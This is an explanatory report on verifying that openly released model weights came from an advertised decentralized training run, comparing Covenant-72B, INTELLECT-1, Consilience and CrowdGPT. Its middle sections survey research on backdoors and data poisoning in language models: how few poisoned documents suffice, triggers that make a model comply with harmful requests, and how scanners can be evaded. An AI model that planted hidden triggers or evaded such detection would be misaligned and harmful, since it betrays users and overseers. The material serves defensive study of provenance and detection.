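# Verifying that released weights came from an advertised decentralized training run

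## What does a release claim about how its weights were made?

In decentralized training, many separate parties use their own computers to train one shared AI model over the internet. The model is a neural network, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. When training ends, the organizer who set up the run may publish the weights as a file that anyone can download and use, and state that the file came from the run. Part of the appeal of an open run is that no single company made the model. Someone who relies on that has to take the organizer's word or find a way to check.

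*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) uses "verification" to mean the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about an AI system, including claims about its development. The claim that certain weights came from a certain training run is about the model's development history, and whether it is true does not depend on the model's quality.

### How a run works

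At each training step, a program feeds the network a batch of text, measures how badly the network predicts it (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Machines in one data center can swap results after every step. Ordinary internet links are too slow for that, so a decentralized run works in rounds, in which each party trains alone for several steps and then the parties combine their results.

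*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training rounds that produced a language model with 72 billion weights. Each contributor (a party that lends computers to the run) starts a round with an identical copy of the shared weights and takes 30 training steps on its own portion of the data. It then calculates the difference between its starting and ending weights. This difference, which papers on these methods call a pseudo-gradient, is the contributor's update, or proposed change to the shared weights. The contributor compresses the update and uploads it to online storage. A validator scores the updates and picks which ones to use. Every contributor downloads the chosen updates, averages them and applies the average to its own copy, so that all the copies match again before the next round.

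A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of a run. Newcomers need one to join, and the release is made from the last one. Continuing a run exactly requires the full training state: the weights, the optimizer's memory (running averages from earlier steps, which shape the next one), the random seeds and the position in the data. Shavit (2023) notes in a footnote to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that with an optimizer such as Adam, saved checkpoints should include the optimizer state. In a decentralized run, this state is spread across contributors. Each Covenant-72B contributor kept two things that a file of the shared weights does not contain: its own optimizer memory, and a store of whatever compression had cut from its past updates, which it fed back into later ones.

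### The parties and what they can see

The organizer chooses the code and data and publishes the resulting weights. It can see the updates contributors send, but not what happens on their machines. A contributor knows what its own machines did and can read the other contributors' uploads, since it has to download them. It can't tell how the others produced them, or see what the organizer does with the weights after the run ends.

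A validator can check more of the run, but not all of it. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gauntlet, the scoring system that Covenant-72B later used, and tested it on a model of 1.2 billion weights. The validator measures the loss on a random sample of data before and after applying one contributor's update at reduced strength, and gives a higher score for a larger drop. It also compares the drop on the data it assigned to that contributor with the drop on other data. The drop should be larger on the assigned data if the contributor trained on it, but not if the contributor copied someone else's update. Each contributor also submits two numbers from every block of weights, which the validator uses to estimate how far that contributor's copy of the model has drifted.

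All this shows the validator what an update does to the model, but not what computation produced it. Lidin and colleagues did not want to prescribe the computation. Contributors could adapt the training script to their own machines, and the system rewarded those who found improvements.

Gauntlet runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, and its design allows for several validators, each with a deposit at risk. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, however, the validator with the largest deposit supplied both the checkpoints for late joiners and the list of selected contributors. *Agora* (2026), a design for runs with open participation, similarly relies on a single "Authorizer" to decide which machines may join, based on criteria such as memory and bandwidth. The admitted machines then interact directly. Whoever holds either role has some power over the result, and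 an outsider has no reason to assume that they are independent of the organizer.

The outsider took no part in the run and wants to check the release, and is called the verifier while doing so. Outsiders have the released file and whatever the other parties chose to publish. Under Gauntlet, contributors use the blockchain to publish the read keys to their storage, so outsiders can in principle fetch the updates too. But the storage belongs to the contributors, and if one deletes an old update, nobody can fetch it anymore.

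### Seven links

"These weights came from that run" is really seven claims, and the whole fails if any one of them does.

1. Starting weights. The organizer claims that the run began from particular weights, either random numbers or a named existing model. The claim is false if it began from some other file, for instance one that the organizer had already trained in private. Shavit describes a trainer who reports one long run as many short ones, each supposedly "initialized" where the last one stopped. The proposed remedy is to make trainers derive their initial weights from a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that a verifier can generate the same numbers again.

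2. Code and settings. This link is false if the program that ran differs from the published one, or if someone changed the settings and left the change out of the account. Changes in mid-run are normal. The Covenant-72B team held the learning rate (which scales each training step) flat for 13,500 steps because too few contributors had turned up, and later cut the strength of the averaged update from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled. Where contributors may alter their local script, the organizer can only vouch for the shared part, such as the format of uploads and the way everyone combines them.

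3. Data and their order. Someone may have trained on text outside the declared set, skipped text inside it, or taken it in a different order. Order counts because each step starts from where the previous step left the weights. A bare list of datasets is too little for a run that changes its diet along the way, as Covenant-72B did when it moved from web text to a curated mixture near the end.

4. Who contributed which updates. The claim is false if one party stands behind several names, if a contributor copied another's update, or if the organizer slipped in updates of its own under an invented name. In the Covenant-72B report, Lidin and colleagues count at least 70 participants and call this a lower bound, because a registered identity can change hands. One owner with several identities would push the true number the other way. Much of the interest of this link lies there: the same updates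 would give the same weights whoever sent them, but a model with many independent makers is a different thing from a model with one maker and many accounts.

5. Selection and combination. Here the claim is that the validator and the contributors followed the stated rule. It is false if the validator let in an update that the rule excludes, if an update counted for more than its share, or if the new weights include a change that nobody uploaded.

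6. Post-run stages. After the decentralized part was over, the Covenant-72B team trained the model further on about 14.8 billion tokens (word fragments) to make a chat version, did so offline, and reported it. An organizer makes this link false by leaving a stage out, or by describing a stage with the wrong data or settings.

7. The published file. The file on the download page should be the output of the last declared stage. It may not be, through a mistake, through a later substitution, or because different people receive different files.

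A contributor can break the links on code, data and identity, but only for its own share of the work. A validator can break the link on selection. The organizer can break all seven, and usually has sole control of the post-run stages and the published file. An organizer could therefore plant a backdoor (hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input) without a dishonest contributor.

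### Checking contributors and checking the organizer

*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) notes that in the common arrangement with a central server, participants rely on the server to combine updates honestly, and the server relies on participants to send genuine ones. Researchers have mostly worked on protecting the server from dishonest participants. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that a trainer keep evidence of having done the work, both to settle who owns a disputed model and to catch untrusted workers who return incorrect updates. Gauntlet and *SENTINEL* (2026) also protect a run against its contributors. *SENTINEL* is designed for runs that split a model's layers among contributors, and the coordinator controls and pays for the checking machines.

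*OVIG* (2026) shows the roles most clearly. A model owner hands training to an outside provider, and an audit committee checks the provider's evidence by replay, which means rerunning recorded pieces of the training and comparing the results with the record. Before the provider starts, the owner publishes the initial checkpoint, the dataset, the training procedure and the details needed for replay, so the party with doubts sets the standard for the check. An outsider examining a decentralized release doesn't have that control, because the party under suspicion chose the code and the data and may also have appointed the validator.

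Methods built for organizers can still be useful to outsiders. If the organizer published enough records, a verifier could redo the validator's scoring and perhaps detect whether it unfairly favored some contributors. If the scoring held up, the verifier would know that the contributors' updates merited inclusion, but the organizer could still have changed the weights in any way afterward.

A few methods are meant for outsiders who want to check a trainer's claims. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes one intended to let any reader confirm that a model came from a stream of data with "no undeclared updates". Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer is malicious and may collude with the prover, a program that runs beside the trainer and records each step. A verifier checks this record and needs the full training state from the start of the run. A decentralized release needs this kind of check,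 but their experiments, on models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, had a single trainer in charge of the hardware, so they did not involve uploads from strangers or a validator choosing among them. Shavit's scheme is also designed for a trainer who may be dishonest, but its verifier is a government or international body that can inspect chips, which members of the public cannot do.

### Hashes, commitments, signatures and transcripts

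Most of these checks depend on a few tools from cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. NIST, the US standards agency, expects that with the functions it approves, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives an output chosen in advance, or two different inputs that give the same output. For practical purposes, then, two files with the same hash are identical, and changing one bit of a hundred-gigabyte weight file changes its hash.

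A commitment is a hash that someone publishes before a check so that they cannot alter the hashed file afterwards without detection. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has a scientist commit to checkpoints during training, and only afterwards randomly selects the stretches of training that a verifier will rerun. The selection uses a number that does not exist at the time of the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, so the scientist can't train honestly on only those stretches and invent the rest. A commitment only fixes a file's contents, so someone can commit to an invented checkpoint as easily as to a real one.

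A long run leaves thousands of files, and a Merkle tree commits to all of them with a single hash. Take four updates, A to D:

```
          root
         /    \
        g      h
       / \    / \
      a   b  c   d
      |   |  |   |
      A   B  C   D
```

The small letters a to d are the hashes of the four files. Joining a and b and hashing the result gives g. In the same way, c and d give h, and g and h give the root. The organizer needs to publish only the root. To show later that file C was among the four, the organizer provides C, d and g. The verifier hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get h, combines g with h, and compares the result with the published root. This proof takes two extra hashes for four files and twenty for a million.

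*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, uses such trees for public logs of website certificates. It adds one prefix to files and another to inner nodes before hashing, which stops anyone from passing off an inner node as a file. It also warns that a misbehaving log can show different versions of itself to different people. The same risk applies to a training run, so a root protects outsiders only if they all see the same one.

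A digital signature is made with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to Chen, Moody and colleagues in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a recipient can use the signature to detect unauthorized changes, authenticate the signer, and show a third party that the signature is genuine. A signed update is good evidence that the holder of a certain key approved exactly those bytes, but poor evidence of how many people were involved, because one person can hold any number of keys.

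Shavit calls the record that a trainer gives a verifier the training transcript, T = {M, D, W}. M is the settings needed to repeat the run, including the random seed and the loss function, D is the batches of training data in order, and W is a series of intermediate checkpoints. A transcript is forged if its data or settings differ substantially from the true ones. A good protocol accepts true transcripts and rejects forgeries with high probability, even if the trainer uses more compute on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit left finding an efficient protocol with proven security to later work.

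The definition assumes a single trainer. M, D and W cover the starting weights, the code and the data, but not who sent which update or how a validator chose among the updates. A decentralized run also needs an update log, which stores the sequence of all the updates that went into the shared weights and the rules for combining them. This log still omits the training steps each contributor runs locally. Between one set of shared weights and the next, up to 20 Covenant-72B contributors each took 30 steps on their own machines, so a complete transcript of one round would consist of up to 20 separate transcripts, each including that contributor's optimizer memory at the start of the round.

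## Why is testing the finished model not enough?

Someone who downloads a model mostly wants to know what it will do, and it isn't obvious that how it was trained matters for that. Two identical files behave identically, however they were produced. If a model gives good answers, refuses the requests it should refuse and writes sound code in test after test, a false account of its training seems to have no practical importance.

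Tests cover only the inputs a tester thinks of, while someone planting a backdoor can choose a trigger that no tester is likely to try. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for deciding on loans. The bank can correctly measure the program's accuracy on applications it held back from training. But the company may still be able to get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits, say in the amount requested, and could sell that service to applicants.

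Experiments on language models support this. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 models with backdoors and compared them with clean twins, which were trained the same way but without the poisoned examples. Average accuracy on four common benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the twins'. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, shifted by up to 10% for backdoors that made a model negative about a topic or a person. Hughes and colleagues recommend watching for such shifts, but an outsider looking at a new release has no clean twin to compare it with. Benchmarks can also miss interference with the training steps themselves. In the *OVIG* experiments, an attack of this kind changed chosen predictions while overall benchmark scores hardly changed.

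### How much poison a large run needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the attacker's share of the training data. Earlier experiments fixed that share, for example at 0.1%. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of text, so large runs would be hard to poison if the share were what mattered.

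Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. The poisoned documents trained a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Including repeats and some extra runs on more or less data, they trained 72 models. They counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity (how unpredictable the output is) by more than 50. A hundred documents did not produce a working backdoor. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

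A larger run therefore needs no more poisoned documents than a smaller one, and they are harder to find. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-weight model was trained on about 155 million documents, and a verifier who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. The experiments stopped at 13 billion weights, but extrapolating to 72 billion at the same ratio of data to weights gives a chance of about 0.3%.

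The pattern also held for behavior less crude than producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing 6.9-billion-weight model and taught it to switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate. This result matters for decentralized releases because the organizer usually runs fine-tuning and other post-run stages alone.

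Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether poison from early training survives the safety training that chat models normally get, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. Their runs also had a single trainer, so they don't show whether averaging updates from many contributors would dilute poison from one of them.

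### What scanners can find

A verifier who has the weights can do more than query the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that works from the model's files alone, without needing a guess about the trigger. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned training examples unusually well.

1. The scanner feeds the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with nothing after it, and records what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, trigger included.
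2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers.
3. It places each candidate before a few harmless questions and scores three signs of a trigger: the model processes the candidate almost separately from the question, its range of likely outputs narrows, and its normal answer becomes improbable. The ten best candidates go forward.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

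Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It flagged 36 of 41 models in which a trigger phrase produced a fixed sentence, and five of six in which the trigger made the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in five.

Two scanners from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse on fixed-sentence models than their developers had reported. BAIT tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output, and ICLScan checks how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from its prompt. ICLScan did worse even though it had the exact target sentence.

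| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | 2026 scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

These are good results for a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase, but the last step needs a way to measure misbehavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the similarity of answers to detect backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, and used an automatic code checker for those that produce insecure code, so any other kind of harm would need a new measure. They also expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond more narrowly to its exact trigger, since at present a fragment often sets it off. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the scanner, recommends it as one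 of several defenses.

The memorization that the scanner depends on may not be general either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looked for it in a model whose backdoor is triggered by an obsessive style of writing about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The paper tested this premise under one sampling setting and did not test the whole scanner.

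Hughes and colleagues gave the defender a different advantage by assuming it knew what misbehavior to look for. They tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, on some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often each produced the misbehavior. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. Because they had included the trigger among the candidates, this result shows how often a defender would recognize the trigger after trying it, not how likely the defender is to find it. Searching the whole vocabulary is feasible for a single-token trigger, but a five-token phrase has more than 10²² possible combinations with a vocabulary of 32,000. Methods that use the model's gradients to guide the search never recovered the trigger in these tests. They found jailbreaks instead, which are other strings that make a model misbehave.

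Some backdoors have no fixed trigger phrase for a tester to find. One group of the *ToxScreen* models turned negative when a certain public figure came up, in whatever wording. This affected between 55% and 100% of a model's answers about the person, reaching 100% in the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because a defender who doesn't already suspect that this person is the trigger has nothing to search for. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover meaning-based triggers by examining a model's internal workings. They already knew what the backdoor did, and they succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

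Some methods need less computation, but the evidence for them is narrower. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) computes a statistic from the weights without running the model. The statistic identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. However, the two base models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, were small and old by current standards, and in models trained with a penalty against the statistic, the trigger was no longer at the top of the overall ranking. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed six open-weight models their own outputs as inputs. This activated a backdoor in 2.16% of iterations and produced two false alarms in 1,185 iterations on clean models.

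The literature contains much higher figures than these, but often for a different task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and detect triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.987 to 0.992 in one of its language-model tests. Both methods flag triggered inputs while a model is in use. This can protect a company that runs the model, but it gives a verifier little evidence before anyone has sent the trigger.

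*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason why such detectors fail. They assume something about what a backdoor looks like, and whoever controls the training can make one that looks different. The paper instead proposes having several providers repeat parts of the training and comparing the results. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a program on the problem from 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls backdoors in large language models an unsolved challenge and advises organizations to check a model's provenance in addition to using their other defenses. The report also describes "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up by accident from its data and that work much like planted triggers, so even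 a hit from a scanner may not prove that anyone did anything wrong.

Suppose a user thinks a release has a one in ten chance of containing a backdoor. If the scanner would catch 88% of backdoors, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' did for fixed sentences, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3%. If it would catch only half, the chance is still about 5%. The 88% was measured on backdoors not designed to evade the scanner, and an organizer can run a published scanner before releasing anything, so the detection rate against a careful attacker is unknown. Scanning is still worth doing because it takes few resources and would expose a careless attacker.

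### Could a better scanner settle it?

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two theorems about undetectable backdoors in classifiers. Classifiers, like the bank's loan program, sort inputs into classes.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, and the classifier gives the opposite answer when an input's fine details encode a valid one. Anyone with the secret key can slightly adjust an input so that it carries a valid signature. Without the key, a tester can't feasibly find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, as long as the signature scheme is secure. Even someone who has seen several backdoored inputs can't make a new one.

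Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a classifier can be backdoored so that no efficient algorithm can tell it from a clean one, even given the architecture, weights and training data. This white-box theorem covers two simple designs built on randomly drawn features: random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. One proof assumes that a problem related to lattices is hard to solve, and the other assumes that a sparse pattern is hard to detect in noise.

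A large language model has many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so it matches neither of those two designs. Goldwasser and colleagues write that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but their white-box theorem is narrower than that, and they leave other training methods as an open question. The theorems therefore don't show that scanning published language-model weights must fail. They do show that good behavior under questioning, however long, can't rule out a backdoor in a classifier, and that in some networks full access to the weights doesn't help either.

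"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" discusses verifying the training instead of the result as one remedy. Confirming the data and every training step would not catch the paper's white-box attack, because the attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The random numbers therefore need to be secured too. For example, the verifier could supply them, or several servers could generate them jointly, provided that at least one server is honest.

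Even if the random numbers were chosen honestly, a true training history does not prove that the model is harmless, because the organizer chose the declared data and could have included 250 poisoned documents. But if the history is true, any poison must be in the declared data or code, where people can search for it, even years later when someone notices odd behavior. If the history is false, the cause may be in data that no outsider has seen.

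### What else depends on the history

A benchmark score is evidence of a model's ability only if the questions were not in its training data, because a model trained on them can do well by remembering the answers. Liu and Sharma give this kind of contamination as a main reason for certifying training runs. Someone with the published weights and questions can reproduce the score exactly and still not know whether the model was trained on those questions.

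Testing the finished model also can't show who did the training, though contributors may receive payment or recognition for their share of the work. *OVIG* points out that a provider can skip part of the work or use plausible but different data and still return a model with normal overall performance. In a decentralized run, one contributor among twenty who skipped work would be even harder to notice in the final scores. The honest contributors would lose part of their reward, and the organizer could advertise a broader effort than took place.

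Finally, people build on openly trained models because of the record that comes with them. A company may pick one because its declared data leave out material it wants to avoid, but it gets no such assurance if the declaration is false. Researchers rely on the record more directly. For their language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models released with its code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states. They could therefore resume the original training from its halfway point, add poisoned data and otherwise follow the original procedure, at a fraction of the cost of a full run. If that checkpoint had come from another run, the model might still have behaved well, but their results would have described a training process that never took place.

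## What have decentralized runs published so far?

None of the well-known decentralized runs has published enough for an outsider to confirm all seven links between a run and its released file. Contributors to Covenant-72B made their updates publicly readable but were not required to keep the files. Psyche, a system from the AI group Nous Research, uses a public blockchain to decide who trains on which data, but keeps only traces of the updates. CrowdGPT, a newer volunteer project, published its exact starting weights but had not yet trained them as of August 2026.

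### INTELLECT-1

The company Prime Intellect organized INTELLECT-1 in 2024, training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens. According to Lidin and colleagues' comparison of decentralized runs, up to 14 groups of machines took part at once, with 112 Nvidia H100 chips between them, and contributors needed approval. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reports that members of the public could at first join only through the company's own platform, by renting H100s that Prime Intellect had selected. People who take part this way help fund a run, but they can provide only weak evidence of how it was trained, since the organizer picked the machines and supplied the platform.

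The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 combined their updates with an all-reduce, in which machines pass partial sums to one another until they all hold the same total. This requires no central server, but it leaves no separate record of each contributor's update unless someone saves one, and nobody can recover the separate updates from the total. An outsider who wants to know who contributed what therefore depends on whatever records Prime Intellect kept.

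### Consilience

Psyche does more of its administration in public. Its central part, described in Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, is a "coordinator" program that runs on the Solana blockchain. The coordinator stores the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next, and supplies the random seed that determines which data each machine trains on. Training proceeds in blocks of, for example, 500 steps. After each block, some contributors upload a checkpoint to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and send its web address to the coordinator.

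An address is weaker evidence than a hash because the owner of a Hugging Face page can replace its files, and the address will then lead to the new ones unless it names a fixed revision. The checkpoint is also one machine's copy of the model. Psyche never averages uncompressed data across all its machines, so their copies differ very slightly. Nous Research considers the differences too small to matter for training, but two honest contributors could still upload files with different hashes.

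The record of updates is even less complete. Contributors send their updates directly to each other, and designated witnesses report to the coordinator which ones they received. To save space, a witness reports them as a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. For each update received, several hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the witness sets those bits to 1. Someone who has an update can later work out its positions and check them. If any of those bits is 0, the witness did not record that update. If all are 1, the witness probably did, though other updates may have set the same bits by chance. Nobody can reconstruct an update from the filter, so it only helps a verifier who already has the updates.

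The first model Nous Research trained on Psyche was Consilience, with 40 billion weights. Nous Research planned to train it on 20 trillion tokens from three public datasets. One was FineWeb-2 with "some less common languages removed", but the announcement does not list those languages, which anyone trying to regenerate the data would need to know. A checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues later evaluated had trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the planned total. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the run as a successful test and moves on to other models.

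In November 2025, the Psyche Foundation listed four 40-billion-weight repositories on Hugging Face. One has a name ending in "init", which suggests that it holds the starting weights, which would be useful to have. The other three have names ending in random-looking strings, such as "7Y9v38s5", and a verifier would first have to find out how they relate to one another. The coordinator's history could help, but Consilience ran on a testnet (a trial network), and testnet operators don't generally promise to preserve history.

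Nous Research planned to check that contributors did their assigned work by having machines duplicate each other's training and measuring how similar the results were. At the time of the announcement, it called making this practical an open problem.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B made much more public, because its contributors kept their updates in online folders, or buckets, that outsiders could read. Templar Research, the group behind organizer Covenant AI's training platform, calls this arrangement auditable in *Checkpoint-One* and says it gives time-stamped records of contributions. But Bittensor, the blockchain behind the run, holds only each bucket's location and read key, which would stay the same if a contributor replaced an update.

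An outsider can rebuild the weights using only the updates that the validator selected, but checking whether it selected them fairly also requires the rejected updates. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round and the validator used 16.9 of the submissions. About three in ten submissions therefore had no effect on the model, and their senders had little reason to pay to store them.

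Deleting old files is also routine, and the project's code includes a script for clearing out a bucket. In January 2026 a developer restricted the script to files whose names start with one of three words, including "checkpoint" and "gradient", the project's term for updates (joellidin, 2026, *revert/TP*). This doesn't show that anyone ran the script on Covenant-72B's records, but it does show that the developers didn't design the buckets as a permanent archive.

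The same code change, made less than four months after the run started on September 12, 2025, made the software reject uploads whose shape doesn't match the model. Rules for accepting updates can change between software versions, so a verifier redoing the validator's selection would need to know which version was running in each round.

The records are also imprecise about the data. Contributors send updates without reporting how much text they processed, and they are free to speed up their own machines. Templar Research therefore estimates the token count by multiplying the number of contributors, the number of steps, the expected batch size and the sequence length, then correcting for failed uploads. With the settings in Lidin and colleagues' report, an average round is 16.9 × 30 × 192 × 2,048, or about 200 million tokens. The advertised 1.1 trillion tokens is therefore the organizer's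 estimate, and outsiders can't use it to determine exactly which text was in the training data.

Covenant AI released checkpoints during the run as well as at the end. Its paper *Covenant72B* reports that the second came at 420 billion tokens. At 200 million tokens a round, that is about 2,100 rounds into the run, with only one earlier release. Without the updates, a verifier can see that the model improved between two checkpoints but can't tell whether anything else happened to it in between.

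The organizer's own descriptions conflict in small ways. On the model card, the page that accompanies the download, Lidin and colleagues name a single dataset, the web-text collection DCLM-baseline. In their technical report they add a final phase of 14.2 billion tokens, about three quarters of which was instructions, synthetic web text, code and math. That phase made up only 1.3% of the training data, but this is roughly 8,000 times the share that 250 poisoned documents took up in the largest model Souly and colleagues trained. The vocabulary size also differs, with 262,144 entries on the card and 262,208 in the report. These conflicts look like the ordinary untidiness of a research project, but a verifier has to know which description to test before a mismatch can count as evidence.

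For the chat version, which Covenant AI trained offline, the report gives the learning rates, batch size and number of steps (57,000 over two stages) but describes the training examples mostly by type. TAO Daily's *Templar and Gradients Deliver Covenant72B Production-Ready DeAI Model* reports that Gradients, another project on Bittensor, applied its own post-training to published checkpoints from the same run. Someone who downloads a chat model under the Covenant name may therefore first need to establish which group did its post-training.

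### Covenant's departure from Bittensor

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a system that was falsely presented as having no single controller. Dare said that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's projects, removed the team's ability to moderate its own channels, and imposed changes to the network without consulting anyone. Steeves responded on social media without addressing the accusations. Bittensor's token lost 15% of its value within two hours.

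The dispute matters for verification because Covenant-72B's records depend on both sides. Dare and Steeves co-wrote the paper on Gauntlet, the system that scored the updates. The blockchain entries that show who took part and where each contributor stored its updates are on the network that Dare accuses Steeves of running alone. Covenant AI's side was also partly centralized. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide from the time of the earlier 1.2-billion-weight run, lists model storage among the parts that were still centralized.

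The released weights do not depend on Bittensor, because they are on Hugging Face and many people have downloaded them. The updates are easier to lose, because they sit in storage that the contributors pay for. The contributors joined to earn rewards for new updates, and now that the run is over and the organizer has left the network, most of them have no obvious reason to keep paying. The Block's report covers the governance dispute and the token price, but not whether the updates can still be downloaded. Anyone could check by reading the bucket locations and keys from the blockchain and trying them. If even one round is missing, the chain of updates from the starting weights to the final ones is broken.

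### Runs that began from another group's weights

A decentralized run may account for only the last part of a model's training. After Consilience, Nous Research announced that it would use Psyche to train a version of its Hermes 4 model on top of Seed-OSS-36B, a finished model from ByteDance. Prime Intellect had already done something similar with INTELLECT-2, from 2025, which began from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Machines run by strangers generated sample answers, each with a proof that the right model had produced it, and trusted machines used the answers to update the weights. INTELLECT-3, from later that year, began from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, but Prime Intellect trained it on a single cluster, so it was not a decentralized run despite its name.

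When a decentralized run starts from a published model, the organizer can identify the starting point by naming an exact file. But even a perfect record of the later training would not show how ByteDance, Alibaba or Zhipu made that file. If the file contained a backdoor, the run could pass every check and still deliver the backdoor to its users.

### Newer projects

CrowdGPT is small by comparison, but it has handled the first link most carefully. *Crowd-v1* gives the rule that generated the starting weights (random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, except in the normalization layers), the seed (42) and the location of the code. It also promises a SHA-256 hash for each file. In principle, anyone can run the code and check whether it produces the same file, as Shavit proposed.

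The project's description is inconsistent about the number of weights, giving 657,787,392 in one place and about 502 million in another. The larger number exactly matches the listed layer sizes and vocabulary of 151,669 entries. At two bytes per weight, it would make the smaller of the two download files 1.3 gigabytes, but the page lists that file at about 1.0 gigabytes, which fits 502 million weights. A vocabulary of about 50,000 entries would give 502 million weights, so most likely someone enlarged the vocabulary and did not update the rest of the page. A verifier could check by downloading the file.

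BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) reports on a proposal for a much larger run, with a trillion weights, on the part of Bittensor that Covenant AI had just left. Its organizers would inherit a system that publishes its training updates. If they also had those updates archived, outsiders could follow a very large run round by round for the first time.

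The table sets the four runs that started from scratch against the seven links.

| Link | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | CrowdGPT (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Described as trained from scratch | Apparent starting file on Hugging Face | Described as trained from scratch | Seed, rule and hashes |
| Code and settings | Training software released | Code released | Settings reported; contributors could alter their script | Code location given |
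| Data and order | Public datasets named | Public datasets named; seed from the coordinator | Datasets described; token count estimated | Not on the model card |
| Contributors | Approved | Approved | Open; at least 70 identities | Open to volunteers |
| Selection and combination | Direct averaging; separate updates need not survive | Witness reports, not the updates | Updates in contributors' own storage | Not on the model card |
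| Post-run stages | Chat version | Raw model, with a refined version planned | Chat version; settings reported, data mostly by type | None yet |
| Published file | Final weights | Several checkpoints | Intermediate, final and chat weights | Starting weights only |

### Compared with fully open central runs

Some developers who train in a single data center publish far more than any of these decentralized projects. Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints and tools for rebuilding the exact order of its training data. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the LLM360 models also include much more than final weights.

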